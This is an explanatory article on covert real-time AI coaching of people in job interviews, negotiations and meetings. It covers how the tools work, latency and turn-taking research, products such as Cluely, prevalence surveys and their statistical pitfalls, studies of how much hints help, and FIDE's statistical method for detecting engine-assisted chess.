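# Covert real-time AI coaching in interviews, negotiations and boardrooms: detection and rules

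## What covert live coaching is and how it works

Covert live coaching is advice, from an AI system or another person, that reaches someone during an event without the knowledge of the others present. For example, a job candidate reads an answer from an on-screen window that the interviewer cannot see, or a negotiator hears a figure through an earpiece and says it aloud. The coached person receives the advice and speaks or acts on it. The counterpart is the person they are dealing with, such as an interviewer, another negotiator, a fellow director, a cross-examiner or an opponent. The organiser, such as an employer, a court, a board chair, an exam body or a chess federation, sets and enforces the rules of the event.

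Covert live coaching predates the software now used for it. In the late 1970s the psychologist Stanley Milgram, best known for his obedience experiments, had students hold conversations while repeating words he spoke to them through an earpiece. According to *Voices off*, a history of that work, a video from December 1977 shows Milgram in a control room behind a one-way mirror, feeding lines to a student. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, put a chatbot in Milgram's place, but a researcher in the next room still had to type the partner's words into the program and read its reply into a microphone. Speech recognition and language models now do both jobs, and a candidate can rent such a system for about $20 a month.

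### What counts and what does not

Advice counts as covert live coaching only if it arrives during the event, the other participants do not know about it, and they would interpret the coached person's words differently if they did.

Help counts as covert live coaching only if it arrives during the conversation and is kept secret. The first condition excludes preparation, such as rehearsing with a chatbot the night before, and interviewers have always assumed that people prepare. The second excludes disclosed help, such as an interpreter, a lawyer at the client's elbow, or an AI tool that the candidate has mentioned. Impersonation is also different, because it deceives the counterpart about who is speaking, whereas a coached person uses someone else's words under their own identity. Articles on hiring fraud often fail to separate the two. *How Cluely Threatens Remote Interviews and Hiring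 Tests* (Victoria, 2026), written for the exam-supervision company Proctor360, moves from answer-feeding software to an FBI alert about operatives who use face-swapping to pass interviews under invented identities. The FBI suggests asking the candidate to wave a hand in front of their face, which can break a live face swap but would not expose a coached candidate, whose face is real.

Reliance leaves the most room for dispute. Wang Yanling, a law professor at South China Normal University, argues that a candidate who secretly lets an AI answer misrepresents their abilities to the employer, even if the employer never banned AI. Makers of the software reply that such help will become so common that nobody will assume candidates are doing without it. If that happened, using it would no longer deceive anyone, but in most job interviews in 2026, employers clearly still make that assumption.

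People rely on different things in different settings. Job interviews, exams and chess tournaments are meant to measure what someone can do alone, so hidden help makes the results unreliable and puts honest competitors at a disadvantage. One student in Guangzhou told a newspaper that the contest can hardly be fair for someone who doesn't use the tools if all their rivals do.

Negotiations and cross-examinations are both adversarial. A negotiator expects the other side to have advisers and a plan, but still relies on the other person's hesitations and concessions being their own. Cross-examination is stricter and comes close to an exam, because the court wants the witness's own memory.

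Board members make decisions jointly and are formally on the same side. Each relies on the others to use their own judgement and keep discussions confidential, and hidden coaching can undermine both. If three directors secretly consult the same model, their agreement is less independent than the chair thinks. The software also has to process the discussion, often on another company's servers.

### The chain from question to answer

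Covert live coaching always involves five steps, each of which can fail in its own way: the system captures the conversation, transcribes it, uses a model to generate an answer, and delivers that answer to the person being coached, who then gives their own version of it.

To capture what is happening, the program listens through a microphone or to the computer's own audio, reads the screen, or does both. Cluely, the best-known American product, does both, according to AIM Research's *This Startup Built an AI to Help You Cheat Scot-Free*. The program misses anything it can't hear or read on the screen, such as a paper passed across a table or a sketch on a whiteboard. In a meeting with several people, it also has to work out who is talking.

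The software must transcribe the speech and, at the same time, detect when the question is over. Numbers and short interjections can cause errors at this stage. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), from a freight company's AI lab in Mexico, compared three AI agents that negotiated freight rates by phone. Two of them chained separate programs for recognition, language and speech. These two sometimes mistook an "ok" murmured while they were talking for consent and registered a deal, one in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15. The third agent, a single model that listens and speaks without separate stages, never did. The researchers concluded that chained systems also need safeguards for spoken amounts. Those agents negotiated on their own, whereas a coached human can ignore a bad prompt. But a misheard price, the most costly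 error, is hard to notice in the middle of a negotiation.

The model's answer can be long if it appears on a screen, but it has to be very short if it is spoken into the ear, since nobody can follow a whispered paragraph while holding a conversation. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-ear assistant built around that limit. It lists negotiations and interviews among the possible uses, along with support for people with autism, social anxiety or memory loss. The system uses two language models. A small one processes the conversation and, at each silence, predicts whether the wearer needs help. If so, a larger one generates a hint of one to three words, or no hint if help seems unnecessary. In a test, 15 volunteers read a passage and then answered questions about it in an interview setting. Their accuracy rose from 37% without help to 87% with it.

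Deciding when to intervene was harder than deciding what to say. On test dialogues, roughly a quarter of the small model's interventions came at turns where the script called for none, and it missed about a quarter of the turns where the script called for one. When the researchers accepted interventions within one turn of the scripted point, both error rates fell to around one in ten. Most of the mistakes were therefore off by only one turn, but in live conversation a hint that comes one turn late may be useless.

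The model also has no information about the coached person's life beyond what it has been given. It will produce a plausible project on request, but it cannot supply the many small facts that a person who did the work could add when asked. Liu Ning, who directs a robotics institute at Jinan University, goes too far in saying that AI cannot make up genuine projects and work experience.

Coaching can reach the person through a screen overlay, phone, earpiece or glasses. An overlay is a window that floats above the video call. It can hold a full answer, but it suits only remote events that the person joins from their own computer, and it draws their eyes. An earpiece leaves the eyes free and works in a physical room, but the person has to listen to it and the counterpart at the same time. Glasses with a built-in display put text in the line of sight, and smart glasses have already come up in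 a London court case.

The coached person, not the software, does the rendering, which means turning the prompt into speech while looking as if the thought were their own. Repeating another person's words is easier than it sounds. Corti and Gillespie cite research in which people did so with a delay of a few hundred milliseconds, even while attending to other tasks. Matching body language to the words is harder. As *The Body That Speaks* points out, gaze, facial expression, gesture and posture still come from the person talking, and they have to fit words that the person did not choose.

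In one experiment, Corti and Gillespie had a woman speak a chatbot's replies, which she heard through a hidden earpiece, to 20 people who expected an ordinary chat with a stranger. Only 3 of the 20 felt that they had talked to a machine, compared with 14 of 21 who read the chatbots' replies on a screen. Yet 15 of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script. Much of the oddness came from the chatbots of 2015, which constantly lost track of the conversation, a problem a current model would not have. The delivery can still seem odd. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told Tech Times UK (*'It's Like an Autocue'*, 2026) that coached candidates pause, fall back on stock phrases and turn "super-formal".

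### Three seconds against a fifth of a second

In ordinary conversation, the gap between one speaker and the next is typically about 200 milliseconds, according to Levinson and Torreira (2015) in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. A speaker needs 600 milliseconds or more to produce a single word from scratch, so people predict where a sentence is heading and prepare their reply while they still listen. *Universals and cultural variation in turn taking in conversation* compared ten languages and found that speakers of all of them keep silences short, with each language's average gap within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. After a silence of 600 or 700 milliseconds, listeners begin to expect a refusal, a "yes, but", or some other difficulty.

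A coached person who waits for the machine cannot prepare in this way. In August 2026, the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) published an investigation, *面试时可3秒作答、窗口“隐身”！AI“枪手”潜入招聘考场*, in which two reporters played interviewer and candidate over a video call. They tried a computer program and a phone app, and both began to write an answer about 3 seconds after the question ended. Reading the first words and starting to speak takes perhaps another half second.

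| Time after the question ends | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | The next speaker usually starts, in ordinary conversation |
| 0.6–0.7 s | Silence begins to suggest a problem |
| 1.9 s | Average first pause of a candidate after a demanding interview question |
| 3 s | First words appear in the newspaper's test |
| about 3.5 s | Earliest point at which the coached person can speak them (estimate) |
| 3.8 s | Average total silence before a candidate's answer to a demanding question |

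The two interview figures come from Brosy, Bangerter and Mayor (2016), in *Disfluent Responses to Job Interview Questions and What They Entail*. They timed 62 applicants for a research assistant job at a Swiss university, who each had to describe four past situations that showed a particular skill. Silence before the answer ranged from a tenth of a second to 35 seconds. A delay that would be bizarre in small talk is therefore quite normal after a hard interview question, though not after an easy one such as "Which city do you live in?"

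When professional recruiters rated the candidates in the Swiss videos from 0 to 100, each extra second of silence, added up over the four answers, went with a rating about 0.45 points lower. If the silence itself caused the drop, three more seconds on every answer would lower the rating by about 5 points. Recruiters also preferred answers that told a proper story, so a coached candidate may well be rated higher overall despite the pauses. A summary of research in James Cook University's *How a Q&A could be career-defining* reports that even answering after four seconds instead of two can change how extroverted an applicant seems.

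Three seconds is not a technical limit either, since engineers who build talking AI agents aim for less than one. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) allots 150 to 300 milliseconds to detecting the end of speech and transcribing it, about 500 to the language model's first word, and 100 to 200 to producing sound. Much of the time saving comes from overlapping the steps. In the worked example in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), transcription takes 400 milliseconds, the answer 800 and speech 400, for a total of 1,600 if each step waits for the previous one to finish. If the speech program starts on the first sentence while the model is still writing the next, the wait falls to about 900.

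A system can also start drafting a reply before the speaker has finished, as people do. The system in *Voice-Light* (2026) does this, and its median delay over 36 measured turns was 758 milliseconds, with a range of 528 to 1,652. In a more closely logged subset, the delay was 667 milliseconds when an early draft proved usable and 1,513 in the four turns when none did, though those four may simply have been harder.

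A text overlay needs no synthetic voice, so it could in principle be even faster. Victoria puts Cluely's delay at one to two seconds but describes no measurement. With an earpiece, the user also needs time to hear the hint. The component times that Chen and colleagues published add up to roughly two seconds: almost one second to collect a stretch of sound, about a quarter of a second for computing, and 0.7 seconds to play two words. Technical improvements will probably keep shortening the delay, but they won't reduce the time a person needs to take in a prompt and say it.

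### The products and their makers

Cluely grew out of Interview Coder, a tool for cheating in programming interviews that Chungin "Roy" Lee and Neel Shanmugam built as students at Columbia University. Lee announced in early 2025 that Columbia had suspended him. By April he had raised $5.3 million for Cluely, which promised to let people cheat on "literally everything" (Morris, 2025, *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool*). Two months later, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz provided a further $15 million. Its partners praised the company's talent for publicity in the episode *Building Cluely* (Lee, Kim, Torenberg and Lee, 2025).

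Cluely has since softened its sales pitch. Early versions of its manifesto encouraged cheating in exams and government certification tests. AIM Research's *Cluely Helped You Cheat, Truely Knows You Did* noted in 2025 that those passages had vanished and that the company now spoke of meetings and sales calls. *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits Lying About $7M Revenue Numbers Last Year* (Speak, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company had moved on to note-taking and productivity features for businesses. Lee also withdrew the figure of $7 million in annual recurring revenue that he had given the press in 2025, so Cluely's own statements are a poor guide to how many people use it. The new marketing also blurs the line between office tools and covert coaching. The same program, listening to a meeting and suggesting replies, can be either, depending on whether everyone in the meeting knows about it.

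China has its own market for covert interview-coaching tools. The Yangcheng Evening News found several products whose operators are based or registered in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Henan. Some of the products are openly advertised as unnoticeable to interviewers. In the newspaper's test, the candidate could see the answer window during screen sharing, but the interviewer could not. Prices range from a few tens of yuan to a little over a hundred. One of the two products the reporters tried also answers written recruitment tests.

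Controlling a handful of companies would not eliminate covert live coaching, because people can do it without a specialised product. A general chatbot in voice mode on a nearby phone does much the same job. Chen and colleagues built an in-ear assistant that ran entirely on an Apple laptop chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, using freely available models, and they published the code.

### How common it is

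The available figures come from hiring. The most quoted is from a 2026 survey by the Institute of Student Employers, a British association whose members include Marks & Spencer and Rolls-Royce. It found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by students during selection, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024 (ISE, 2026). Misconduct includes more than live coaching, but the most common forms were unauthorised AI use in interviews and in online assessments. Tech Times UK, citing the Guardian, says 66% of respondents to the same survey reported at least one case of a graduate misusing AI in an interview, which is a closer measure of live coaching.

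Both numbers count employers, and an employer needs only one case to be included. If 1% of candidates are coached and a firm interviews 300 people, the chance that at least one of them is coached is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Nearly every employer in a survey could therefore have seen the problem even if only a small share of candidates cause it.

In 2026, the Chinese recruitment platform Nowcoder surveyed more than 800 firms. Of these, 37.8% thought AI cheating had increased, and 25.9% thought cheating in technical tests and interviews had increased. These figures reflect firms' impressions of the trend and don't show how common cheating is.

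Estimating how common covert coaching is requires three terms from testing theory. The base rate is the share of all participants who are coached. The detection rate is the share of coached people whom a test flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom it flags. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are coached, a test with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 80 coached candidates and 90 honest ones. An employer who counted flags would report that 17% of candidates cheat, when 10% do, and more than half of the accused would be innocent.

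Fabric, a company that sells AI tools for screening interviews, analysed 19,368 technical interviews held between July 2025 and January 2026 and found "cheating signals" in 38.5% of candidates, or 48% in purely technical roles. According to Victoria's article, dedicated tools such as Cluely and Interview Coder made up 45% of the methods detected, voice mode on general chatbots 34%, and older tricks such as a second screen 18%. Fabric and Proctor360, which passed the figures on, both profit from alarm about cheating. A more serious problem is that no independent check established which of the flagged candidates had really used hidden help.

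If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of candidates flagged is *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*. When that share is 38.5%, *b* varies widely depending on *d* and *f*.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Base rate that would produce 38.5% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 38.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 77% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% | 35% | 8% |

In an earlier Fabric analysis of 50,000 candidates, the share flagged for cheating rose from 15% in June 2025 to 35% in December. This rise has the same weakness, because more candidates may have cheated or the software may have become more likely to flag them. The British and Chinese surveys also show increases, so some of the rise is probably real.

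Recruiters who judge by eye also make false accusations. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reported a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they took for AI. Those recruiters suspected that the applicant was not a person, rather than that a real person was being coached. The figure is again the share of recruiters who made at least one such mistake, not the share of candidates wrongly rejected.

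## How much a few hidden hints help

The damage covert live coaching can do depends on how many people use it and how much it helps them. Chess offers the cleanest measurement of that help because every game has a definite result and a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human, gives advice that is almost always good. Chess players who cheat also have a reason to use hidden advice selectively, at only a few moments in a game, because this is harder to detect than copying every move.

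### One or two moves in a chess game

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of the chess engine Stockfish play each other at a reduced Elo rating of 1500, the level of a person past the beginner stage. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the expected score between two players can be calculated from them. A third copy, set to 3190 and so stronger than the world champion, followed the game and could tell White what to play, but only a fixed number of times. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Keren averaged the scores of a million games for each condition, so chance hardly affects the results.

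| Hints to White | Average score | Elo difference | Gain over no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 10 | – |
| Five, at random moments | 0.585 | 60 | 49 |
| One, well timed | 0.705 | 151 | 141 |
| Two, well timed | 0.822 | 266 | 255 |

The Elo figures come from the formula 400·log10(s/(1−s)), where *s* is the average score. With one well-timed hint, *s* is 0.705, which gives an advantage of 151 points. Moving first already gives White about 10 points, so the hint itself adds about 141. A player rated 1500 who received one such hint in every game would score like a player rated about 1640.

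One hint at the right moment helps far more than five at random, and a single random hint gave no gain (0.512). At most points in a game, a hint is wasted because the weak player's own move is nearly as good as the engine's, or because one side is so far ahead that a better move changes little. In a few positions, a single correct move can decide the game, but only if the player can then keep the advantage without help.

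When Keren tested one to four hints with a simpler timing rule, the score rose with each hint, from 0.656 to 0.762, 0.838 and 0.907. The second and third hints added less to the score than the first, partly because a score cannot exceed 1. Measured in Elo, each of the four hints added roughly 80 to 110 points.

These numbers probably overstate what a human cheat would gain. Keren compared how well engines and human players on the website Lichess, all rated about 1500, turned good positions into good results. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engines averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Across all the positions compared, the humans fell short by about 0.08, so Keren lowers the estimate for one hint from 0.71 to 0.63, which is still a gain of about 80 Elo points. Even the lower figure may be too high, although Keren calls it conservative, because the humans fell furthest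 behind in the strongest positions, and a well-timed hint creates such positions.

The simulated helper could also estimate how the weak player would continue and choose when to give a hint, an advantage many real cheats lack. People who must decide when to ask for help don't know which of their own moves are mistakes. Keren also tested only one pairing of strengths. Grandmasters make fewer serious mistakes for a hint to correct, but they are much better at turning a winning position into a win, so a hint could be worth more or less to them.

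### Live suggestions in customer support

The largest studies of live advice in conversation come from customer support. The conversations are typed, and the employer supplies the tool, so nobody is deceiving the organiser. But as in covert coaching, the agent gets suggestions during the conversation, is the only one who sees them, and decides whether to use them.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a company that sells business software. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and its developer had trained it further on the company's own chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Managers introduced it to different agents at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had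 it with those still waiting. Access raised problems resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3, but the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. Most of the gain was therefore in speed, which matters less in an interview or a negotiation than the quality of what someone says.

The tool helped weak agents much more than strong ones. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth did not become measurably more productive, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Gains were also largest among new agents, while agents with more than a year's experience gained nothing. The researchers suggest that the tool passes on the best agents' habits, so those agents learn nothing new from it. They also suggest that the prompts may distract the best agents or tempt them to accept an adequate reply instead of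 writing a better one.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. Of 5,940 fairly new agents, 2,895 received an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Over four weeks in early 2024, the agents with access identified problems 7.9% faster, and customers rated them 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem just as often as before. The average gains were small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. The researchers estimate that using the suggestions raised ratings by 0.18 points but did not reduce repeat contacts.

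The advice improved the impression an agent made but not the solution, which is a problem for interviewers because they have only the impression to judge by.

At Alibaba, too, the weakest agents gained most. Access to the tool raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. The top agents who used the tool spent more time in other chats and took 9% longer to reply. Part of the lowest fifth's gain may have happened without the tool, because people selected for very low scores usually drift back towards the average. The 0.81 points almost equal the group's simple before-and-after change, from 2.18 to 2.98. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same drift in their own data and found no strong sign of it.

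If the pattern holds in hiring, covert coaching would mainly help candidates who would otherwise do badly, which would blur the differences an interview is supposed to reveal. The support studies don't show how large the effect would be. Their tools were trained on thousands of chats about the same products, an advantage a job candidate's tool lacks, but current language models are far better than GPT-3.

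### Coding interviews

The most direct test in interviews is small and used ChatGPT as it was in 2024 or earlier. Mroczka's *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?* describes a trial on interviewing.io, a website where software engineers practise job interviews. Experienced engineers had to rely on ChatGPT to solve a programming problem set by an interviewer who didn't know they were using it. The calls had sound but no video. The organisers excluded five people who had not followed the instructions or whose questions turned out to be unsuitable, which left 32 interviews.

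The pass rate was 73% among candidates given questions word for word from LeetCode, a public collection of programming problems. It was 67% with modified LeetCode questions and 25% with questions written from scratch. The platform's average pass rate was 53%, and most interviews there use LeetCode-style questions.

These percentages represent 8 of 11 candidates, 6 of 9 and 3 of 12. If each of the first 11 had a 53% chance of passing without help, 8 or more would still pass about 16% of the time. The trial therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT raised the pass rate even on stock questions. The result for new questions is hard to interpret because the organisers had no figure for how unaided candidates do on them. They had also told participants not to rely on their own skills to pass, whereas a real coached candidate would combine those skills with the model's help. Models have also improved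 so much since then that the 25% is a poor guide to what a candidate could achieve with one now.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar questions in their support study. The tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by about 14%, against 10% for the most common topics and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew the common problems well, and the tool had too few examples of the rarest to learn from. Live advice helps most when the model can supply something the person doesn't know. This also explains the large gain in the earpiece test by Chen and colleagues, where the questions had definite answers.

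### Negotiations

In negotiation, live advice has so far brought no measurable benefit. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips online in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could leave both sides better off, but nobody knew the others' values. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An "advisor" proposed a move that the player could accept or change, a "coach" commented on the move the player had planned, and a "delegate" acted for the player without asking. Players could decline the help at any turn and could not see whether the others were using it.

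The researchers measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have earned. Human groups without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier experiment. Access to the advisor raised the average by 0.006 and access to the coach by 0.026, but neither increase was distinguishable from zero. The delegate raised it by 0.084, which was suggestive but no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

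In games with the advisor, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created 3.2 units of joint value on average, against 2.7 for trades people devised themselves. But players asked for help with only 55% of their offers, and they altered 29% of the proposals they received, more often making the trade smaller than larger. They took even less notice of the coach. Only 30% changed an offer after its feedback, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time. The model was also slow, taking 10.55 seconds on average when players had 60 seconds for each offer.

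Covert advice may still help a negotiator despite this result. All three players had access to the AI, so the experiment did not measure what one coached player gains against two uncoached ones. The model was also only a little better than people at this game, averaging 0.595 when it played all three seats. Even if every player had followed its advice perfectly, the expected improvement over human groups would have been about 0.06. With a standard error of 0.04, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size. A stronger model or a more complicated deal would leave more room for advice to help.

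AI advice can be hard to use even when people have time to read it. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) compared a specially built AI coach, ChatGPT and a traditional handbook as ways to prepare, with 267 participants. People valued the chance to rehearse with an AI, but they often found its guidance wordy and fragmented. If that is a problem during preparation, it will be worse during a negotiation, when there is less time to read.

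### The cost in attention

A coached person has to follow the conversation and the advice at once. In *The Interviewer's Perspective*, Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026) studied this by coaching interviewers, using 18 people who had conducted research interviews before. Each held three short video interviews, the first without AI and the other two with live AI prompts. One version of the prompts showed keywords when the interviewer pressed a button, and the other automatically offered complete follow-up questions. The interviewee, a research assistant playing a role, saw only an ordinary video call.

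The interviewers asked an average of 5.8 follow-up questions on their own, 9.8 with keywords from the AI and 8.7 with complete questions from it. About three questions per assisted interview came from the AI. The assisted interviews also lasted longer, 13.8 minutes with keywords and 12.7 with complete questions, compared with 10.1 without help. Questions per minute rose by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Practice may account for some of that increase, because the unassisted interview always came first. The number of questions also doesn't measure their quality.

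Participants later described reading the prompts while trying to listen, which one compared to "having a conversation with two people". Good suggestions took more effort than bad ones, which interviewers could dismiss at a glance. They had to weigh a promising idea against their own, and some kept wondering about it after deciding not to use it. One said that an AI idea could "paint over" the question she had been forming. The delays averaged 3.3 seconds for keywords and 1.9 seconds for full questions, and participants found the resulting silences awkward because the interviewee did not know what they were waiting for.

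The questionnaire results do not fully match these accounts. Participants rated their mental workload after each interview, and the scores did not differ significantly between interviews with and without AI. With only 18 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The tool may also have removed about as much work as it added, since several participants were glad to have a question ready when their minds went blank.

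A coached candidate or witness probably has a harder time than these interviewers did. An interviewer can skip a prompt and move to the next item on the list, but someone who has just heard a question has to answer it. A coached person also has to hide the tool, which the interviewers had no reason to do. Mroczka's candidates, who did have to hide it, all reported that managing ChatGPT made the interview harder, even though their cameras were off.

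### Where conversation differs from chess

None of these conversation studies limited how much advice people could get, so they have no equivalent of Keren's figures for one or two hints. Conversations do have decisive moments. In a price negotiation, one fact about what the seller accepted last time might help more than an hour of suggested phrases. But the value of a chess hint depends on conditions that conversations rarely meet.

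A chess engine at full strength is almost never badly wrong about a position between two weak players, and a player can make the move it suggests without understanding it. Someone who gives a spoken answer may have to explain it. In Mroczka's trial, one candidate presented a perfect solution but then struggled to justify an incorrect statement from ChatGPT about how its running time would grow. People who are working fast don't reliably filter out such errors. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated agents used a suggestion in 40% of chats where the AI's diagnosis matched the category they finally recorded, and in 37% of chats where it did not.

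A chess position also stays the same until the player moves, so a hint that arrives after ten seconds is as good as an instant one unless the player is short of time. But in the interviews that Liu and colleagues observed, some useful prompts appeared only after the conversation had moved on, and one participant found it "weird" to go back.

Advice can also be correct and timely but unsuited to the person who has to deliver it. The chip traders often reduced the AI's offers to more even swaps. This lowered their immediate gain, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that modest, symmetrical offers show good faith and help build trust, which would matter to people who expect to deal with each other again. Liu's interviewers wanted suggestions that suited their own way of asking questions. The mismatch can be more serious for a job candidate, because a polished answer may imply expertise that the candidate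 then has to keep up for the rest of the interview.

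## How chess catches players from their moves

A chess player who takes moves from an engine leaves evidence in the record of the game, because anyone can run an engine afterwards and count how often the player chose the same move. But a high count proves little on its own, because strong players find many of the engine's moves unaided. The organiser also has to know how many matches an honest player of the same strength would produce in the same positions, and how far luck could raise that number.

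Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the method that FIDE, the international chess federation, relies on for this.

### From moves to a z-score

An engine first analyses every position in which the player had to move and gives each possible move a value, usually in hundredths of a pawn. Regan's standard screening covers turns 9 to 60. It skips the first eight turns because many players know their opening moves by heart.

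A statistical model then turns the values into probabilities. If one move wins a rook and all the others lose, almost anyone will find it. If four moves are about equally good, even a grandmaster will often pick a different one from the engine's. The model has two settings, which Regan fitted to a very large number of past games. Sensitivity is how well a player tells apart moves of similar value, and consistency is how reliably the player avoids bad mistakes. With settings typical of a given rating, the model predicts how likely a player of that strength is to choose the engine's top move in each position.

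The last step compares the prediction with what the player did. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the comparison as

z = (Σm − Σr) / √(Σr(1−r))

For each position, *m* is 1 if the player chose the engine's first choice and 0 if not, and *r* is the predicted probability of that choice. Σ means the sum over all positions, so Σm is the actual number of matches and Σr is the expected number. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical gap between the two that luck produces. The model treats each position as the flip of a biased coin that lands heads with probability *r*, which has variance r(1−r). An obvious move, with *r* close to 1, therefore adds almost nothing to the variance.

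Suppose a player makes 200 moves over eight games, in three kinds of position. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Kind of position | Number | *r* | Expected matches | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 0.95 | 38 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.45 | 45 | 24.75 |
| Difficult | 60 | 0.25 | 15 | 11.25 |
| All | 200 | – | 98 | 37.9 |

The standard deviation is √37.9, or about 6.2. A player who matched the engine 110 times would have a z-score of (110 − 98) / 6.2, or 1.9, which is unremarkable. With 120 matches the score would be 3.6. A player who copied the engine on all 25 moves of a single game, with the usual mix of positions, would score almost 6.

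The rate at which human players match the engine's moves varies less with playing strength than one might expect. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an article for chess arbiters, Regan gives an expected match rate of 39% for a player rated 1400 and 61% for one rated 2800, about the level of the world's best. A player rated near 2100 matches the engine on about half of all moves. If a fifth of positions have an obvious best move, the rates in the remaining positions run from just under 25% to just over 50%. Even the best humans therefore choose a different move from the engine very often, so someone who copies its every move stands out quickly.

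The narrow range also means that a wrong rating skews the result only modestly over a few games, but the error becomes more statistically significant as moves accumulate and luck averages out. For example, a fast-improving teenager might play 300 points better than an outdated rating suggests. If the match rate rises evenly with rating, the teenager will produce nearly 5 more matches per 100 moves than the model predicts. Over 100 moves, that is about one standard deviation. Over 900 moves, it is 42 extra matches against a standard deviation of 15, which gives a z-score of 2.8 without any cheating.

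FIDE's version of the method combines three tests, each with its own z-score. The first, move-matching, is the count described above. The second also counts any move that the engine rates as highly as its first choice, because the engine lists equal moves in an arbitrary order. The third, the average scaled difference, measures how much value the player's moves lost compared with the best moves, and gives mistakes less weight when one side is already winning easily. A player who avoids the engine's first choice but always picks a strong alternative would have little effect on the first score but a much larger effect on the third.

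### Screening and the full test

Calculating precise probabilities for every position takes hours of computing per game, which is far too slow to do for every player in a large tournament, so Regan works in two stages.

The screening test compares each player with broad averages for their rating. Its scale is based on the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 50 is therefore what the rating predicts, and 60 is two standard deviations above it. Once the software has the games, it can score a whole tournament within an hour of the end of play.

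A high screening score is only a reason to look more closely. About 1 honest performance in 750 reaches 65, so a big event such as the Chess Olympiad should produce one or two such scores. About 1 in 30,000 reaches 70, and FIDE's prize events generate close to 100,000 individual performances a year, so around three honest players a year should reach 70 by luck. In 2023 Regan found a score of 75 for a player rated in the 1400s who had won only 4 points out of 9, an unlikely result for someone cheating successfully. Anyone who searches through enough honest players will find some who look guilty, which statisticians call the look-elsewhere effect.

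Screening also helps arbiters deal with complaints. Players who suspect an opponent often check the game with an engine at home. An engine's top choice can change as it calculates, and an accuser may count a match if the opponent's move was the top choice at any moment. They may also count only the stretch of the game where the moves happened to match. The screening software runs the engine for a fixed time and counts all the moves in the range. If the score is below 60, the arbiter can usually dismiss the complaint unless there is more specific evidence.

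The full test replaces the broad averages with predictions for the positions the player actually faced. In the example above, 112 matches would be 2.3 standard deviations more than expected, or about 61 on the screening scale. But suppose that 20 of the 60 difficult positions were actually obvious, perhaps because the opponent kept making threats with only one possible reply. The expected number of matches would rise by 20 × (0.95 − 0.25), or 14, to 112, the same as the player's total. According to Regan, the most common outcome of a full test is that the positions turn out to have been easier than usual, and a player who scored above 65 in screening often falls back into the normal range.

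Only the full test can support a statistical judgement about a player. Regan has resisted making its results available quickly during tournaments to prevent what he calls a "rush to judgment".

### The thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set out how high the combined z-score must be. They apply from 18 November 2024 and so far recognise only Regan's method as approved.

| Situation | Required z-score | Honest performances that reach it by luck | Matches needed in the 200-move example |
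|---|---|---|---|
| Online, no other evidence | 4.25 | about 1 in 94,000 | 125 |
| Over the board, no other evidence | 5.00 | about 1 in 3.5 million | 129 |
| Other evidence available | 2.50 | about 1 in 160 | 114 |

A score above either of the first two thresholds creates a presumption of cheating, which the player has to rebut if FIDE brings a case. A score of 2.50 or more can only support other evidence, such as a phone found on the player.

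These rules appear to be current. FIDE (2025) updated its definitions for fair play cases and the related financial and title rules in December 2025. The published decisions of its Council and General Assembly meetings up to late September 2026 do not change the thresholds (FIDE, 2026).

The threshold is higher over the board because cheating is much rarer there than online. Regan estimates that roughly 1 in 10,000 players cheats over the board, or perhaps 1 in 5,000, compared with close to 1 in 50 online. At the rate of 1 in 10,000, about 10 of every 100,000 performances over the board would come from cheats. If the test caught half of them, a threshold of 4.25 would flag 5 cheats and about 1 honest player, so the result would not be conclusive. At a threshold of 5.00, luck would push an honest player over the threshold only about once in 35 years.

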